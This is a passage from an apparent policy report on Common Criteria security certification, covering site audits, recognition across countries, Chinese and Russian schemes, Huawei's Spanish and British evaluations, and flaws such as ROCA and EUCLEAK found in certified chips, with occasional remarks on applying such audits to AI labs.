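2. **Site security target.** The applicant describes the site, the threats to it and the measures against them, and lists the ALC tasks that the laboratory will carry out. Configuration management and development security are compulsory.
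3. **Evaluation.** The laboratory studies the site's documents and visits the site to check that staff follow them. There may be no product to examine yet, so the evaluators concentrate on the site's processes and can use records from earlier products.

A company that fails can redefine the site's scope and try again, so it could leave out a badly protected building, much as a developer can leave a weak component out of a product's security target. Anyone relying on the certificate has to check that it covers every place where the company handles the product.

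A site certificate lasts a little over two years, compared with five for a product. BSI certified a chip factory in Taiwan from 19 March 2025 to 10 May 2027 (BSI, *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A*, 2025) and one in South Korea from 20 June 2024 to 16 July 2026 (BSI, *Samsung Electronics Pyeongtaek Factory building/line P3*, 2024). The shorter period makes sense because a site hires new staff and changes its network, while a certified product version stays the same.

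GlobalFoundries has kept its Dresden certificate up to date. BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2024) was valid until 15 May 2026, and its successor, BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), is valid until 2 June 2028. The new certificate carries the same disclaimer as a product certificate.

### What the auditors check

The general Common Criteria methodology requires evaluators to judge a site's security measures but does not set a minimum. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether a fence or a background check was good enough. European certification bodies, developers and evaluators dealt with this by collecting their shared practice in SOG-IS's *Minimum Site Security Requirements*, which ENISA adapted for the EUCC. The table lists the October 2023 version's requirements for sites that work on smart cards and similar devices.

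| Area | Main requirement | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | At least two lines of defence, one to detect intruders and one to stop them | A fence with vibration sensors, then a concrete or brick wall |
| Access | Entry only for people who need it, with a log of every attempt | A badge plus a PIN or fingerprint, and a gate that admits one person at a time |
| Networks | Separation from other networks, no wireless connections, and no outside access to sensitive designs | Terminals with only a monitor, keyboard and mouse, so that nobody can copy files |
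| Staff | Careful selection, and a duty of confidentiality that continues after they leave | A criminal record check, where local law allows it |
| Secrets | Several levels of secrecy, with access limited at each level | Two authorised people present whenever anyone handles the most critical material |
| Transport | Protection that lets the recipient detect theft or tampering | Sealed boxes in a tracked van that two people never leave unattended |
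| Scrap | Destruction that leaves nothing useful to an attacker | A mill that cuts each edge of every chip three times, under video surveillance |

A site must achieve each objective that applies to it, but it may use measures other than the examples if it can show that they work as well. The evaluator Peter van Swieten, in *Experience with the JIL document*, found the examples very useful because they helped evaluators understand the extent of a requirement and helped developers know what to expect. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

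The rule on zones shows how the measures depend on each other. The site should be able to prove that breaking through the wall or door takes longer than the guards need to arrive. A wall that takes an intruder ten minutes to break through meets this condition if the guards arrive in eight minutes, but not if they move to a more distant post and need twelve.

Auditors can check what happened before their visit because the requirements oblige sites to keep records, including logs of user activity, visitors and failed logins. Administrators must not be able to access the logs of their own activity, and somebody should check those logs at least monthly. If a site claims to cancel departing staff's access rights immediately, an auditor can pick a few people who left last year and compare their departure dates with the dates their access was cancelled.

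Evaluators give extra points to an attack on the finished chip if it requires confidential design documents, so the rules on secrets also affect the attack's score. ENISA wants sites to use the same levels of secrecy as the points system. If anyone in the factory can open the documents, evaluators should not give the extra points.

An AI lab could adopt much of this list, including the rules on staff, visitors and logs, but would struggle with the network rules. Systems that hold sensitive designs must not run in environments shared with others, and nobody may work on those designs from home. A chip designer can work under these conditions, but an AI company that serves a model to the public has to keep its weights on machines that answer requests from the internet, often in another company's data centre.

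### Two chip factories in Wuxi

Hua Hong Semiconductor has two neighbouring factories in Wuxi, China, near Shanghai, that make chips for smart cards and other security products. *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025), dated 31 July 2025, lists the laboratory SERMA Safety & Security as evaluator and France's ANSSI as certification body. Fei works in the company's customer quality department.

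In Fab 7, the scope covers the security room, the server room, the clean room, the warehouse for security products and the area where staff prepare customers' design data for production. In Fab 9, it covers only the security room, the server room and the clean room. The two factories write no source code, so the requirements on development tools do not apply.

Hua Hong lists four kinds of asset: its security policies and procedures, the customers' design data, test data, and the masks, wafers and scrap. It does not treat the integrity of its production machines as an asset, although it says it has measures to protect it. The target then describes seven threats:

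- a burglar with ordinary tools, who may wear the site's work clothes as a disguise;
- an experienced thief with special equipment, perhaps hired for the job;
- a skilled hacker who attacks the network from outside, also possibly for pay;
- an employee, contractor or trainee who mixes up products or changes a machine's settings by accident;
- staff or subcontractors, such as cleaners, who get access they should not have;
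- an outsider who bribes or blackmails an employee;
- an attacker who intercepts a shipment between sites.

Fei admits that a hired thief "may not be completely defeated" by ordinary security measures. Hua Hong's countermeasures include safes, strong rooms and splitting sensitive data such as keys, so that a thief who gets in still can't take everything. To guard against bribery, the security target suggests that two authorised employees should always be present and that no single person should know a whole secret.

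In its security target, Hua Hong claims the life-cycle requirements of EAL6, including ALC_DVS.2, and assumes attackers with high attack potential. Its customers could therefore use the result in product evaluations up to that level. The factory in China also had to meet the second version of the minimum requirements, written in Europe and dated March 2025. China did not need to join a recognition agreement for this, because the company chose to seek the certificate and let the auditors in.

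### Who accepts the results

Before a laboratory can use site certificates for a product, it must check that the sites fit together. The Common Criteria guidance calls this step "splicing" and describes it as the most crucial point of the process. Even if each site is secure, the connection between them may not be. For example, a wafer factory may expect the testing company to collect the wafers in a guarded van, while the testing company expects the factory to send them. Each site security target must therefore state what the site needs from the others. The laboratory also checks that every site is prepared for attackers at least as strong as those the product must resist.

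In the guidance's example, Australia certifies a product whose developer works at sites all over the world. Schemes near each site evaluate it, and the Australian scheme checks only how the sites work together. Reuse saves work only if the second laboratory accepts what the first one did. atsec's *How to Write Site Security Targets* (2006) set the goal of sparing other evaluators from re-evaluating the site security target or rereading all the evidence.

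No CCRA member has to accept the results, however, because the procedure is guidance and the CCRA does not require mutual recognition for documents of this kind. Japan's certification body can rely on a German site certificate or send its own evaluators. It publishes SOG-IS's version of the minimum requirements on its website, which suggests that Japanese evaluators use them but does not show that Japan accepts European audits.

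The 2014 cut to EAL2 also removed most site examinations from what CCRA members must recognise, because the development security requirements (ALC_DVS) only begin at EAL3. For example, CCN's *Certification Report* (2026) certifies an electronic passport by MK Smart of Vietnam at EAL4 with several additions, including ALC_DVS.2. The other SOG-IS members recognise the examination of the development sites, but a Canadian agency need not. A collaborative protection profile could include ALC_DVS only if it met the CCRA's condition of reproducibility.

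Site audits matter most in Europe, where the duty to recognise an EUCC certificate for a chip extends to the laboratory's conclusions about the factories. BSI's latest Dresden certificate already refers to EUCC procedures. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, advertises in *Site Certification* that public and private schemes can reuse its site audit reports. TrustCB is describing its own service, but the shared requirements make the claim plausible.

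Two states that wanted to rely on each other's audits of AI labs could copy the European approach and first agree on minimum requirements. They would also have to decide how much of the audit report to share, because the auditors' findings would help a thief. A site security target can be public because the applicant may leave out confidential details, but a foreign government could not judge a lab's security from that document alone.

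### Remote visits during the pandemic

Travel restrictions during the Covid-19 pandemic made it hard for evaluators to visit sites abroad. SOG-IS introduced temporary rules that allowed remote visits, and the mobile industry association GSMA did the same for its audits of network equipment makers. atsec's *Do remote site visits work* reports that the company carried out remote site visits for evaluations at EAL3 and above, with developers, auditors and certifiers working from home in different countries.

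Sweden's certification body, which belongs to the defence procurement agency FMV, found that the pandemic procedures had worked very well and used them to revise its permanent policy on how certifiers supervise site visits and testing. FMV's *New procedures for site visit oversight and testing oversight* still requires the evaluator to perform a site visit and, in doing so, to consider the requirements for mutual recognition, the temporary SOG-IS instructions and an international accreditation rule on using information technology in audits. It is unclear whether the EUCC now allows evaluators to make the visit itself remotely.

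Both assessments come from organisations that had a practical interest in continuing to work, and neither compares remote and in-person visits to the same site. Remote auditors can read logs and interview staff almost as well as they could on site. But they see only what the person holding the camera shows them, so they are less likely to notice a propped-open fire door or an employee who lets a stranger in.

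### What a site audit can miss

Even an ordinary visit lasting five days would cover less than 1% of a certificate's two-year lifetime, and the staff would normally know when to expect the auditors. Records help to cover the rest of that time, but the site itself keeps them. A company determined to deceive its auditors could falsify the records or move sensitive work to a room outside the audit's scope.

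Hua Hong's seven threats include a corrupt employee but not dishonest management. The suggested defence against bribery is to have two people present, which does not work if a manager orders both of them to copy a design. The minimum requirements also have the security manager report to top management, which is sensible if the company wants to protect its customers' secrets. Most chipmakers do, since they would lose business after a theft. An AI lab also has good reason to protect its weights from thieves, but it might be less willing to tell a government about a break-in or to slow down its research for security.

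Foreign intelligence services are also largely missing from the threats considered. ENISA's examples of intentional attackers are an individual hacker and a criminal organisation. A site must withstand highly capable attackers, and the hired thief or hacker in Hua Hong's security target could in principle work for a state. But an intelligence service can also place several employees in a company over many years, or attack a supplier first. The requirement that two people be present is effective only if they are not working together.

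A government can also use the law against a site on its own territory, for example by ordering a factory to hand over a customer's design. Fences and guards don't protect against such an order. ENISA asks for a policy that sets out officials' access rights, where this applies. A European auditor can check that the policy exists, but can't prevent the host government from demanding more access.

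## China and Russia: security evaluation outside the arrangement

China and Russia both have national versions of the Common Criteria, but neither belongs to the CCRA, so its members don't have to accept Chinese or Russian certificates, and neither country has to accept anyone else's. Both governments run their own certification systems, partly to control which foreign products enter sensitive networks and to find out what those products contain.

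### China's standard and the bodies that apply it

The Chinese version of the Common Criteria is GB/T 18336. atsec's *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* describes it as identical to the international standard, and China has adopted the evaluation methodology too. Evaluators in China and Germany can therefore work from much the same instructions. The current edition of GB/T 18336 took effect on 1 November 2024, according to Code of China's *GB/T 18336.1-2024* (2024).

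China's system also appears to be organised like those within the arrangement. The Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) regulates certification, and a national accreditation body checks the laboratories and certification bodies. One of the main certification bodies is the China Cybersecurity Review Technology and Certification Center, founded in 2006 with the central government's approval.

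"GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, so GB/T 18336 is voluntary unless another rule requires it. In June 2022 atsec counted 339 national standards on information security, of which only one was mandatory. A foreign vendor's obligations in China depend much more on the rules for selling and using products.

### The dispute over compulsory certification

In August 2007 China notified the World Trade Organization that it planned to make certification compulsory for 13 types of security product, including firewalls, secure routers, databases, operating systems, smart-card software and anti-spam products. The plan covered all commercial sales, and CNCA intended to enforce it from May 2009.

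A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Beijing (2008) describes how Timothy Wineland, an American trade official, tried to talk CNCA out of the plan in May 2008, arguing that no other country required security certification for ordinary commercial products. American companies also complained that the plan relied only on Chinese standards and that all the testing laboratories were affiliated with the government.

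Wineland asked whether companies would have to hand over source code. CNCA's Liu Weijun replied that all products above a certain assurance level would need a source-code review, as under the Common Criteria. Common Criteria evaluators do already study part of the source code at EAL4, but a developer chooses whether to seek an EAL4 certificate and can pick a laboratory it trusts. Under the Chinese plan, a company that didn't want a state-affiliated laboratory to read its code would have had to give up its sales in China.

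The two sides met again in July. According to US Embassy Beijing's *China Not Yielding On Certification Scheme* (2008), CNCA's head, Sun Dawei, said China wanted a single set of standards, one certificate and one mark, which would reduce duplicate testing. The CCRA also aims to reduce duplicate testing, but Sun wanted to do so within China alone.

On 29 April 2009 China limited the requirement to products sold to the government and postponed it by a year, to 1 May 2010. The Office of the US Trade Representative welcomed the change but remained "very concerned" about the rule for government purchases (USTR 2009). A few days before the rule took effect, the United States and Europe were still pressing China to drop it (McDonald 2010).

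By then the American position was weaker, because the United States had itself required evaluated products in its national security systems since 2002, though the Chinese rule covered a broader range of government purchases.

The concession on commercial sales did not last either. In June 2017, eight years after limiting compulsory certification of commercial products, China brought it back through Article 23 of its Cybersecurity Law, which requires certification or testing before anyone sells the network equipment and security products on an official list. The authorities published a longer list in July 2023, and amendments in force since 1 January 2026 added penalties for selling listed products without certification or testing.

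### Cryptography and graded protection

In China, cryptography has its own regulator, now called the State Cryptography Administration. In 2008 its director, Qiang Zhijun, told Wineland that four of the 13 product types (databases, operating systems, routers and smart-card software) would need a separate cryptographic test. Four dedicated laboratories would carry out the tests and review the source code every time. Vendors could use foreign algorithms if these were public and passed the tests. A router maker would therefore have had to satisfy two regulators and submit its source code for review whatever the product's assurance level.

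The Ministry of Public Security runs a third system, the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which grades computer systems rather than products, from level 1 to level 5, the most sensitive. According to the trade-policy database of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, the scheme prohibits government authorities from buying foreign IT products for systems that count as critical infrastructure. Tech Wire Asia's *China sets up new battle over computer security* cites a manager at a Chinese inspection company as saying that unpublished government policies from 2008 either required domestic security products for classified systems or gave them priority.

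For such systems, mutual recognition would do little for a foreign vendor. An American firewall might meet every requirement of GB/T 18336 and still be excluded because of its origin.

### Russia's trust levels and the search for hidden functions

In Russia, the main certification authority for security products is the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a defence agency that protects state secrets and counters espionage. The certification rules are based on a government decree of June 1995, so they are older than the CCRA. NSTU's *Постановления Правительства РФ*, a Russian university's list of decrees, includes this decree. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic intelligence agency, also approves products for sale.

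Russia also uses the Common Criteria, under the name GOST R ISO/IEC 15408. For example, the Bank of Russia's *Профиль защиты прикладного программного обеспечения автоматизированных систем и приложений кредитных организаций* (2021) is a protection profile for banking software in the usual Common Criteria format.

FSTEC's certification also depends on a national scale of "trust levels". Laboratories began using the scale on 1 June 2019, according to slides by FSTEC official Dmitry Shevtsov. FSTEC's order *Требования по безопасности информации, устанавливающие уровни доверия к средствам технической защиты информации* (June 2020) makes the trust-level requirements mandatory for products that protect state secrets or other information to which the law restricts access.

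The numbers run in the opposite direction to EALs, so a lower number means a stricter examination. Tech in Japan's *Review of changes in the 17th order of the FSTEC*, a translated Russian article, gives the minimum levels that applied to state information systems from June 2020:

| Class of state system | Minimum trust level of its security products |
|---|---|
| 1 (most sensitive) | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
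| 3 | 6 |

The stricter levels, 1 to 3, are presumably for state secrets. Russia has adopted the standard that defines EAL4, but trust level 4 involves a different examination, and a buyer could confuse the two.

Since June 2019, laboratories have also had to follow an FSTEC method for finding vulnerabilities and "undeclared functions", which are things the software can do that its documentation doesn't mention, such as opening a hidden administrator account. In an ordinary Common Criteria evaluation, evaluators mainly check whether an outsider could defeat the product's security. Russian laboratories also check whether the developer has hidden something, which is a natural concern for a government that buys from a rival's companies.

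### Source-code reviews of Western products

A laboratory needs the source code to search thoroughly for undeclared functions. A Reuters investigation, published in Fortune as *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), showed that Russian authorities asked Western companies for it well before the 2019 method. FSTEC's records listed reviews of 13 Western products from 1996 to 2013, less than one a year, and 28 reviews in the following three years, about nine a year.

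IBM, Cisco, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee allowed reviews of their code. The reviewers usually worked in "clean rooms", secure facilities where nobody could copy or alter it. SAP hosted reviews on its premises in Germany, and McAfee did so in the United States. A company that refused risked losing access to a market worth an estimated $18.4 billion in 2017.

In 2016 Symantec, an American security company, refused to let laboratories such as Echelon evaluate its products. Echelon, a Moscow company, had received medals from Russia's defence ministry and worked with the military. Its chief executive said it was private and independent, but Symantec decided it was not independent enough and accepted that it would do little business in Russia.

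American officials feared that the reviewers would pass on flaws for use in cyberattacks. A clean room prevents reviewers from copying the code, but they can still remember a flaw they find in it. None of the officials who spoke to Reuters could name an attack that a review had made possible. This is only weak evidence that the reviews were harmless, because an intelligence service would try to hide how it had found a flaw.

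The dispute reached the White House that autumn, when it issued a warning to American technology companies. Fortune (2017) reported in an article on the warning that Echelon had reviewed the code of ArcSight, a security product then owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for FSTEC. American law generally let officials stop such reviews only if the product had restricted military uses or the sale broke sanctions.

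Russia had some reason to fear hidden functions. The source code reviews became more common after the 2013 reports about Dual_EC, although reading source code would not necessarily have revealed a weakness in that random number generator's constants.

FSTEC now has much less to review. Since 1 January 2025, Presidential Decree No. 250 of May 2022 has banned Russian state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from using security products from "unfriendly" countries, which include the United States and all EU members. On 1 March 2026, FSTEC Order No. 117 replaced the main rules for protecting state information systems. Russia's certification system continues, but mainly for Russian products.

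### Why neither country is in the CCRA

Neither China nor Russia is on the Common Criteria Portal's list of members, and there appears to be no public record that either applied. An application could have failed without public notice, since the portal publishes admissions but not applications.

The closest thing to an invitation came at a meeting in 2008, when Wineland suggested to Liu that the two countries discuss the role of the CCRA at some point. Liu answered only that China's requirements were based in many ways on the same standards. This account comes from the American side, but it suggests that China saw its use of the same standards as a defence of its own system rather than a first step towards membership.

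Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one, which would be a major obstacle today because both the United States and Ukraine would have to consent. To issue recognised certificates, China or Russia would also have to go through shadow certification and open its files to foreign experts. China would struggle to make the required statement that no law favours the products it certifies, because it prefers domestic products.

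Membership would also conflict with the purpose of both national systems. Even as an accepting member, Russia would have to treat an American EAL2 certificate as equal to its own, although nobody had searched the product for undeclared functions. The CCRA would let Russia refuse the certificate for products that handle classified information, but FSTEC's requirements also cover other restricted information.

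China also has less to gain from joining, because its companies can get recognised certificates abroad. atsec lists phones by Oppo and Huawei that it evaluated for the Swedish and Italian certification bodies in 2021 and 2022. Chinese companies therefore get one of the main benefits of recognition without their government taking on any of the obligations.

### Huawei's Spanish certificates

Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, has used CCN, the Spanish intelligence service's certification body, in the same way. In June 2020 CCN issued an EAL4+ certificate for the core software of a Huawei 5G base station, which connects phones to the mobile network. Huawei paid for the evaluation by DEKRA, a commercial laboratory, which repeated all of Huawei's functional tests and confirmed the results.

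The evaluation did not cover the base station's hardware or its operating system. Because Spanish law restricts who may transmit on mobile frequencies, DEKRA tested the connection to phones with an emulator. CCN openly reported that Huawei supplied this emulator for the testing of its own product. The plus sign stands for the basic requirement for handling flaws (ALC_FLR.1) in CCN's report, but for the next one up (ALC_FLR.2) in the legal notice in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2020), Spain's official gazette.

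The other SOG-IS members, which then included Britain, recognised the whole evaluation, and CCRA members elsewhere recognised it up to EAL2. They were relying on the Spanish certification body's work, so none of them had to trust Huawei or China.

A later certificate shows that such recognition can mean little. In July 2023, four years after Huawei applied, CCN certified a software library called DOPRA SSP at EAL4+. Many Huawei products use this library, which checks messages for damage, monitors memory and records security events. Its security target lists no threats, and assumes that the applications sending data to the library are not attackers and that the people installing it are trustworthy.

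The library had publicly known potential vulnerabilities, some of which might have let an attacker run code using malformed data. The evaluators concluded that none could be exploited if the assumptions held. This may be correct, and CCN explains it in the public report. SOG-IS members recognised the certificate in full, but an operator whose network does not meet the assumptions learns almost nothing from it about its own risk.

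### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain examined Huawei's products much more closely. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded it, but the centre's staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. A board chaired by the head of the NCSC has overseen the centre since 2014, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young auditors check every year that Huawei's headquarters does not interfere.

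| | Spanish certificate for 5G software | British evaluation centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what to examine | Huawei, through its security target | The NCSC, after consulting network operators |
| Who examined it | A commercial laboratory | About 40 security-cleared specialists |
| Who paid | Huawei | Huawei |
| How long it lasted | 19 months, for one version | Continuous, aiming to cover each relevant product every two years |
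| What the public learned | That the product passed, and under which conditions | The main types of defect and whether Huawei was fixing them |
| Who else had to accept the result | SOG-IS and CCRA members, within their limits | Nobody |

The centre's results were far less favourable than the certificates. It completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and memory errors in publicly accessible parts of the software.

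The software for Huawei's 4G base stations was one product with "a significant number of major defects". A version of it had received a Spanish certificate, Centro Criptológico Nacional's *Certificate CCN-CC-014/2017* (2017). Both results can be right, because the Spanish laboratory checked the claims in a security target, while the British specialists judged the overall quality of the code and may have examined other versions. An operator choosing equipment would still have learned much more from the British evaluation.

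### Matching the source code to the shipped software

The centre also tried to establish whether the source code it examined was the code that ran in British networks. In a build process, software tools turn the source code that programmers write into a binary, the machine-readable file that customers install. A vendor could show inspectors clean source code but ship a binary made from different code, either deliberately or because its build process was disorderly.

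The way to check is to repeat the build:

1. Huawei gives the centre the source code and a description of the build tools.
2. The centre builds its own binary from them.
3. It compares this with the binary that Huawei ships from China, and Huawei must explain any differences.

Huawei offered four products for a pilot. By early 2019 only one, a piece of broadband equipment, had a build that the centre could repeat, and British operators could not use that version because it did not fit their existing networks. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some tools gave different results each time. After eight years of inspections with full access to the code, the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the examined source code matched the software in use.

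The board blamed poor engineering, and the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) emphasised this finding. It is less reassuring about the equipment than about Huawei's motives, because any attacker can exploit an accidental flaw.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei delivered eight builds that met the NCSC's requirement in 2020 and promised to do the same for all official releases of network products sold to Britain from that December. Huawei also fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre had reported that year. But a matching build proves only that the inspectors read the right code, not that the code is good, and the board saw no overall improvement in the quality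 of the software.

The same problem affects the Russian clean rooms, since a reviewer who only reads source code can't tell whether the product the company ships was built from it. It would also arise with AI labs, where inspectors would need to know that the systems they examined were the ones the lab used.

### What ended the British approach

Political decisions limited the centre's role more than its own findings did. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, and Huawei could no longer rely on chips made with American technology. The NCSC feared that it could not give enough assurance about products redesigned around other parts. On 14 July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove what they had by 2027. Spain had certified Huawei's 5G software less than six weeks earlier. Britain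 was committed to recognising that certificate, but not to buying the product.

The sanctions also affected the centre directly, because it was on the American sanctions list as part of Huawei's British company. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products, but the centre still had to examine equipment already in the networks.

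While it lasted, the arrangement with Huawei gave Britain detailed knowledge of a rival state's products without any recognition agreement. Britain could set the scope, choose the products and tell Huawei what to fix. To keep its British customers, Huawei accepted a risk similar to the one Western companies took in Russia, since the NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, could have exploited the flaws. But it took about 40 specialists to examine one company's equipment for one country, and any other government that wanted the same knowledge would have had to negotiate its own access.

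## Flaws found in certified products

Huawei's certified 4G software had serious defects, and researchers have found more damaging flaws in products that passed much deeper evaluations, including chips in ID cards, computers and security keys. In four well-known cases, an attacker could obtain a secret key that the chip was meant to protect.

| Flaw | Certified product | Depth of evaluation | Time undetected | Extent |
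|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips that generate RSA keys | EAL5+ for some chips, EAL4 for TPMs | At least five years | At least 1 billion chips |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | A TPM from STMicroelectronics, among others | "High", exact level not reported | About a year after certification | Six certificates, number of devices unknown |
| Minerva (2019) | Athena IDProtect smart card | "High", exact level not reported | About seven years, or ten for the component behind it | One certificate confirmed, 32 more possibly affected |
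| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon chips that sign data with ECDSA | Attacks of high strength, or moderate for TPMs | 14 years | Whole product families, number of devices unknown |

TPMs (trusted platform modules) are chips that protect a computer's keys. RSA and ECDSA are widely used methods for digital signatures.

### ROCA and the Estonian ID card

An RSA key pair consists of a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which must stay secret. Both depend on two large prime numbers that nobody else can guess. The German chipmaker Infineon began using a shortcut called "Fast Prime" to find such numbers around 2010, according to its *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*. The shortcut left a pattern in the numbers, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the chip. In *ROCA*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017)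 estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 for a common key length.

Researchers found the pattern in January 2017 by analysing large numbers of keys from smart cards, without access to the chips' design. The evaluators had that access, but BSI's certification of the function had revealed no weakness. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists one affected chip that BSI certified in 2014 at EAL5+, with the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis.

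Nemec and colleagues reported the flaw to Infineon in early February and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Infineon developed a fix with its customers and BSI and submitted it for certification. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident report from an Austrian health-service provider that went to all EU members in June 2017, but named two other products and a company that had not made the chip. Estonia had 800,000 affected ID cards, and its government received the information it needed only in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

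According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), vendors and the international notification system both failed, and the useful warning came from researchers. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, partly because a new card needed its own certification. Estonia updated the existing cards instead. In November it blocked the electronic credentials on 760,000 of them, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017).

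The same flaw affected identity documents in ten other countries and territories, including Italy, Spain, Brazil and Malaysia. Some revoked the credentials outright. Estonia's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, complained that other countries were staying silent about the problem.

### TPM-Fail, Minerva and EUCLEAK

The three later flaws all arose because the time a chip needed for part of a calculation depended on secret numbers. Someone who measured that time precisely enough could work out the key.

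ANSSI certified STMicroelectronics' TPM in 2018, a year before researchers published the TPM-Fail paper. TPM-Fail identified one affected certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues later found six that matched the vulnerable versions.

The Minerva flaw affected an Athena smart card that France certified in 2012. The card used cryptographic functions that France had certified in 2009. Their security target described a secure version and a fast version, and warned that the fast one offered no protection against certain measurements. The card probably used the fast version by mistake. If so, the 2009 evaluation was sound, and the card's developer and evaluators overlooked the warning.

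Janovsky and colleagues count both products among those with high assurance levels but do not report what ANSSI did about the certificates.

In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) demonstrated a flaw on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, and traced it to Infineon's cryptographic library. He estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and almost 30 smaller reviews of changes. The attack requires a few minutes with the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche listed passports, cars and cryptocurrency wallets among the products that might be vulnerable, but did not test them.

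Roche informed Infineon and the French and German authorities in April 2024 and published his work in September. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with corrected software. It continued to analyse other products, shared information through the SOG-IS disclosure process and announced that the German ID card was not vulnerable. Owners cannot update the library on most chips already in use, so these chips will stay vulnerable until replaced.

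There appears to be no public record of a state refusing German or French certificates after any of the four flaws. This is not very surprising, because recognition concerns only how the evaluators worked. Estonia could accept that every laboratory had followed the rules even though 800,000 of its cards were unsafe.

### How a shared component spreads a flaw

Makers of ID cards build on certified chips, so a flaw missed by the laboratory that evaluated the chip may end up in every product that uses it, whichever country certifies the product.

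ROCA shows how hard it can be to trace affected products. The two products in the Austrian report had German certificates, whose documents refer to two Infineon chips. More than a hundred other certificates refer to the same chips, but the French certificate for Estonia's card does not. The card used a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library. To find the card, an investigator had to know that the library was the problem and look for every chip that contained it.

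Public records were of limited help. The main American vulnerability database at first mentioned only TPMs and mostly listed laptops, although the flaw also affected most Infineon smart cards. A search of the official Common Criteria portal for the library's version number found 32 certificates. Software by Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Some of the products covered by these 119 certificates may be safe, since a product's documents can mention a certificate even if the product doesn't use the certified component.

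Recognition may make this problem worse, because a second laboratory does not examine the chip again and so has no chance to find the flaw. EUCLEAK suggests that the loss is small for new kinds of attack. Roche's list of affected chips includes one that the Dutch scheme certified in 2023, so that scheme missed the flaw too, although its laboratory may have reused German results.

Once somebody has found a flaw, a public list of the components in each certified product would help more than a second evaluation. It would have let Estonia search for the flawed library as soon as Infineon confirmed the problem. States that accept each other's certificates for AI labs would need a similar list, since several labs may depend on the same chips, software or data centres.

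### What the sec-certs study measured

The four cases are famous because evaluation failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this across the whole Common Criteria system. Their software did the following:

1. It collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official portal and converted the attached documents to text.
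2. It compared each product's name, maker and version with the entries in the American vulnerability database.
3. If they matched closely enough, it assigned the known vulnerabilities for that entry to the certified product.

Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand, and 89% of the matches were correct. The software found a matching database entry for only 13% of all certificates. It linked 3,114 vulnerabilities to 362 products, or about 7% of the products in the records. The real share is probably higher, because many flaws never enter the database.

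The study found only two distinct vulnerabilities in certified smart cards: ROCA and a flaw in an NXP chip used in Google's Titan security key. The researchers concluded that the smart-card industry does not report its flaws to the database, and left smart cards out of the remaining analysis.

Among the other products, 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. Some of these were in parts of the product that nobody had evaluated, and others may have required attacks that were unknown at the time, so the figure doesn't mean that laboratories overlooked all of them.

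The remaining 41% were already public when the certification body issued the certificate. Evaluators are supposed to search public sources for known weaknesses, so they may have missed these flaws. The developer may also have fixed them in the certified version, but the public documents usually don't mention such fixes.

The study also tested whether products that went through stricter examinations had fewer or less severe flaws. The table gives its correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means stricter requirements always go with fewer or milder flaws.

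| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level (EAL) as a whole | −0.02* | −0.28 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Quality of configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03* | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of functions and interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
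| Flaw remediation | 0.06* | 0.14* |

\* No statistically significant link with fewer or milder flaws.

Products certified to stricter requirements had slightly fewer flaws at best, and their flaws were somewhat less severe. Even the strongest correlation, −0.35, accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in how products rank by severity. Flaw remediation, which the CCRA recognises even without a collaborative profile, showed no benefit, perhaps because developers with good procedures for handling flaws also report more of them.

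None of this shows that stricter evaluation made the products safer. A developer that can afford an EAL4 evaluation may also employ better programmers, and products at higher levels are often smaller, with fewer functions that could go wrong. The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them, so a popular operating system will have more known flaws than an obscure encryption device. The study counts flaws in parts of a product outside the evaluated boundary, and it excludes smart cards, which make up most of the products that went through the deepest examinations.

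### Why laboratories miss flaws

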